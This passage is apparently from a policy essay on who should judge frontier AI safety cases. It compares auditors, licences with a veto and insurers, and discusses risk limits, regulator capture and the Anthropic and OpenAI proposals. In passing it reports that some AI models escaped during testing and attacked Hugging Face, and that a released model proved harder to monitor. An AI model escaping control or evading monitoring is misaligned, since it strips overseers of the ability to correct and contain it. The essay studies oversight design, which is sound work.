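| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily soon.

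They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who looks only at the best-known product can miss a riskier version elsewhere. For example, an auditor who tested the public version of Anthropic's model could have correctly reported that its filters worked, while contractors were using the model without them.

If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company could still release the model, though it might have trouble explaining the decision to customers or a court.

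This design is weak on who pays the auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives, but they only require someone else to pay from the third level up. Given what happened in Gujarat, that requirement seems to start too late. The "auditor of auditors" they propose, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, would help if it also repeated some of the auditors' work.

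A public body could instead appoint the private auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) finds that this would reduce conflicts of interest but could cause delays and limit the supply of audits.

A third design is a licence with a veto, as in the offshore industry. The developer would send its safety case to a licensing body and wait for acceptance. A veto over public releases alone would come too late to prevent some of the danger, because the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. The developer would also need approval before large training runs and before its staff used a powerful new model widely.

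In the fourth design, the adjudicator is an insurer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance against AI risks. If a company needed insurance to sell its model, an insurer could block the sale by refusing coverage. Insurers know how to price risk, and they lose money if they are careless.

But an insurer counts only what it might have to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the policy pays out at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, while the insurer expects to pay only $50 million. It could charge $100 million and make a profit on a very dangerous model. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to pandemics. An insurer also earns its premium only by agreeing to cover the model, so it isn't fully independent.

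| Power | Published comment | Audit opinion | Licence with a veto | Insurer's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptance criterion | Developer | Developer, unless a law or standard sets one | Legislature or licensing body | Insurer, for losses it covers |
| Producing the evidence | Developer | Developer, with checks by the auditor | Developer, with checks by the licensing body | Developer, with whatever the insurer demands |
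| Writing the argument | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Judging the argument | Developer | Auditor gives an opinion, but the developer decides | Licensing body | Insurer decides on cover; this blocks a release only if cover is compulsory |
| Interpreting disputed wording | Developer | Auditor, for the purposes of its opinion | Licensing body, subject to appeal | Insurer and courts, for the policy |
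| Changing the rule | Developer | Developer, unless a law or standard sets it | Legislature or licensing body | Insurer, when the policy comes up for renewal |

Only the licence provides fully independent adjudication. Even then, if the developer still set its own criterion, the licensing body could only hold the developer to what it had chosen to promise.

### What a binding verdict would change

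An adjudicator could apply a criterion set before the developer had a finished model to sell. Suppose a legislature sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 50 people or more. A developer would know the limit before it spent billions of dollars on training. The legislature could revise the limit as it learned more, but it would have to do so in public.

The burden of proof might matter even more than the limit. Suppose experts' estimates for the invented chat model range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and nobody can narrow the range. In California, the state would have to prove that the developer had broken its own framework, so the model would probably stay on sale. Under a rule like the one for oil platforms, the developer couldn't release the model because it hadn't shown that the model met the limit.

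Verdicts would also become comparable. At present one company calls a risk "low" and another says it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, so nobody can tell which model is safer. A single adjudicator would apply the same definitions to both. Its reasons, if published, would serve as precedents. For example, if it rejected a trial because the novices had access to the model for only an afternoon, other developers would know to run longer trials.

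An adjudicator could also count harm to people who have no connection with the company. In the example of the $2 billion release, counting that harm lowered the highest acceptable risk from 4% to 0.2%. A fair adjudicator would have to count what users gain as well. Regulators may find this difficult, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a medicine that arrived late. An adjudicator could therefore be too cautious, just as a company isn't cautious enough, because neither bears all the consequences of its decision.

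Finally, what counts as "safe enough" would become a public decision instead of a company's belief. People who disagreed could read the reasons, appeal or vote for a different limit. But that requires a legislature, or a body answerable to one, to choose the criterion. If a panel of scientists chose it privately, their opinion would only replace the company's.

### One estimate, two verdicts

An adjudicator can disagree with a developer even when they agree about all the evidence. Suppose both accept these estimates of the yearly chance that somebody uses an AI model in an attack that kills at least 50 people:

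- with only a rival's model on sale, as now, 5 in 10,000;
- with only the new chat model on sale, 5 in 10,000;
- with both on sale, 6 in 10,000, because most attackers who could use one could use the other.

The developer uses marginal risk, while the adjudicator applies an absolute limit to each model as if that model were the only one. The limit is 2 in 10,000, the same as the British figure for industrial accidents of this size.

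| | Developer | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that counts | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Highest risk allowed | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Verdict | Release | Refuse |

The developer could object that rejecting its model only reduces the public's risk from 6 to 5 in 10,000. That is correct if the adjudicator has no power over the rival, but an adjudicator with that power must reject the rival's model too.

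Suppose both companies then improve their filters, so that each model's own risk falls to 1.5 in 10,000 and both models now pass. If they overlap as much as before, the total risk with both on sale is about 1.8 in 10,000, less than a third of what it would have been.

Neither company had much reason to pay for those filters unless the other did too, since attackers could have switched to the unfiltered model. Anthropic dropped its promise to meet an absolute standard because of this kind of problem, and an adjudicator with power over all the main developers could largely solve it.

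The adjudicator couldn't solve the problem if the rival had published its model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, because nobody could recall the model. A strict absolute limit would keep the careful company's model off the market while barely reducing the danger. The adjudicator might reasonably allow an exception based on marginal risk, but it should decide for itself when the exception applies.

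### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic already supports adjudication in principle. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". These third parties would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and "determine which such arguments are adequate". Anthropic acknowledges that without such governance, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In the shorter term, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

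This is a significant concession, because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer currently make that decision. The company gives up little until somebody proposes a law, but it will find it harder to argue later that outsiders couldn't make the decision.

OpenAI has proposed a shared criterion without saying who would apply it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

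OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. It wants the first safety check to focus on how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, reports that the company does not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence would pass the check. The analysis adds that an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

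OpenAI released Astra even though the company's own tests had found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor. Another company might have concluded from the same results that people couldn't monitor it well enough. The choice of reviewer therefore matters, because companies that judge their own models could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence even if they share a limit.

The companies have the expertise to judge one another's safety cases, but a body that doesn't compete with any of them would be a better judge. A company might reject a rival's safety case to slow it down, or approve a weak one in the hope of getting the same treatment. OpenAI's proposal would be much stronger if it gave an independent body the power to require a pause.

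### Could an adjudicator do the job?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety case, and most could earn more working for the developers. Britain's offshore regulator had a similar problem when its system began, with more than 200 safety cases to assess within two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. An AI adjudicator would deal with far fewer developers, though their models change much faster than oil platforms. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since a levy of $1 million, roughly the minimum cost of an audit at the second level, would be 0.05% of the value of the invented release.

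An adjudicator could use AI for some of the checking, but *Who Audits Whom* warns that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of a system built on the same model. If each misses 10% of faults, both miss the same fault 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% of the time when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. The adjudicator should therefore avoid relying on the developer's own model to check the developer's work.

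An independent adjudicator would also depend on the developer for most of its evidence, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Repeating a random sample of the developer's tests would help. If the developer had misreported ten results and the adjudicator repeated a random fifth of all the tests, it would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. If the developer had misreported only one, the chance would be 20%, so the penalty for being caught would have to be severe to deter misreporting.

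Rechecks don't reveal tests that the developer never ran. The adjudicator would need its own testers and a safe way for employees to contact it. The developer should also have a legal duty to hand over unfavourable results, a duty Boeing did not have.

Capture is harder to prevent. The adjudicator's staff might hope for jobs at the companies, and politicians might press it to help the country's developers. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's certification offices were understaffed and that its system of delegation still carried a risk of undue pressure. Understaffing can make capture worse, because a regulator without enough experts has to rely on the manufacturer's.

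A compulsory levy would make the adjudicator less dependent on any one company, and waiting periods could stop its staff from moving straight to a developer. The adjudicator could also publish its technical experts' recommendation whenever its managers overruled them. FAA managers might have hesitated to overrule their own engineers if they had been required to explain why publicly.

A more basic objection is that nobody may be able to judge these cases yet. Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing the risks of frontier AI, so an adjudicator might make arbitrary decisions and present them as science. Companies face the same uncertainty, though, when they decide whether to release their models. The lack of consensus is a reason for any judge to be modest, but it doesn't give companies a better claim to judge themselves.

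This objection is stronger against a very strict limit, because no existing test could show that a frontier model met it. So a legislature might have to start with a looser limit.

The adjudicator could begin with facts that people can already check, such as whether the filters run on every platform and whether training takes place without an internet connection. To judge the chance of an engineered pandemic, it could consult experts who disagree and publish the range of their estimates with its decision.

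### Delay, false reassurance and rivals abroad

Six months is a short wait for an oil platform that may operate for decades, but a long one for an AI model. Users would lose the benefits of a better model in the meantime, including help finding security flaws before attackers do.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Britain's offshore regulator comments on the design of a new platform early enough for the operator to change it. An AI adjudicator could start reading the safety case while the model was still in training. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a small update wouldn't need its own analysis. The adjudicator could also work to a deadline, provided missing it didn't count as approval. Otherwise a developer could win approval by submitting more evidence than the staff had time to read.

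Some delay is also useful. METR wanted more experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 than Anthropic had time to run during the review. A developer that couldn't release its model without the results would have a good reason to run the experiments.

Approval might make people too confident, as the Nimrod's safety case probably did. Customers and governments may be less careful once a model is officially approved, and a company may cite the approval when somebody sues it. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Some offshore engineers question whether documents of more than 800 pages reduce risk or mainly provide work for consultants.

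An adjudicator could limit this danger by stating what it checked and which assumptions its verdict depends on. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Approval of the chat model could lapse, for example, if the company switched off the pathogen filter for any group of users. To notice such a change, the adjudicator would need continuous monitoring as well as the original document.

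Foreign rivals are a more serious problem. A country that held back its own developers might lose its lead to countries that didn't, and still be harmed by their models. It could require approval for every model sold within its borders, as the EU does in a weaker form, but attackers abroad could still use the models it rejected.

Anthropic suggests that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Each government would then need a way to check that the others were complying. Brundage and colleagues think the fourth level of assurance could eventually verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they considered it infeasible in January 2026.

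Until such checks exist, foreign competition is a reasonable argument for a looser limit, or for an exception when a foreign model already poses the same danger. It is a weaker argument for letting each company judge itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and a single American adjudicator could hold all three to the same standard.
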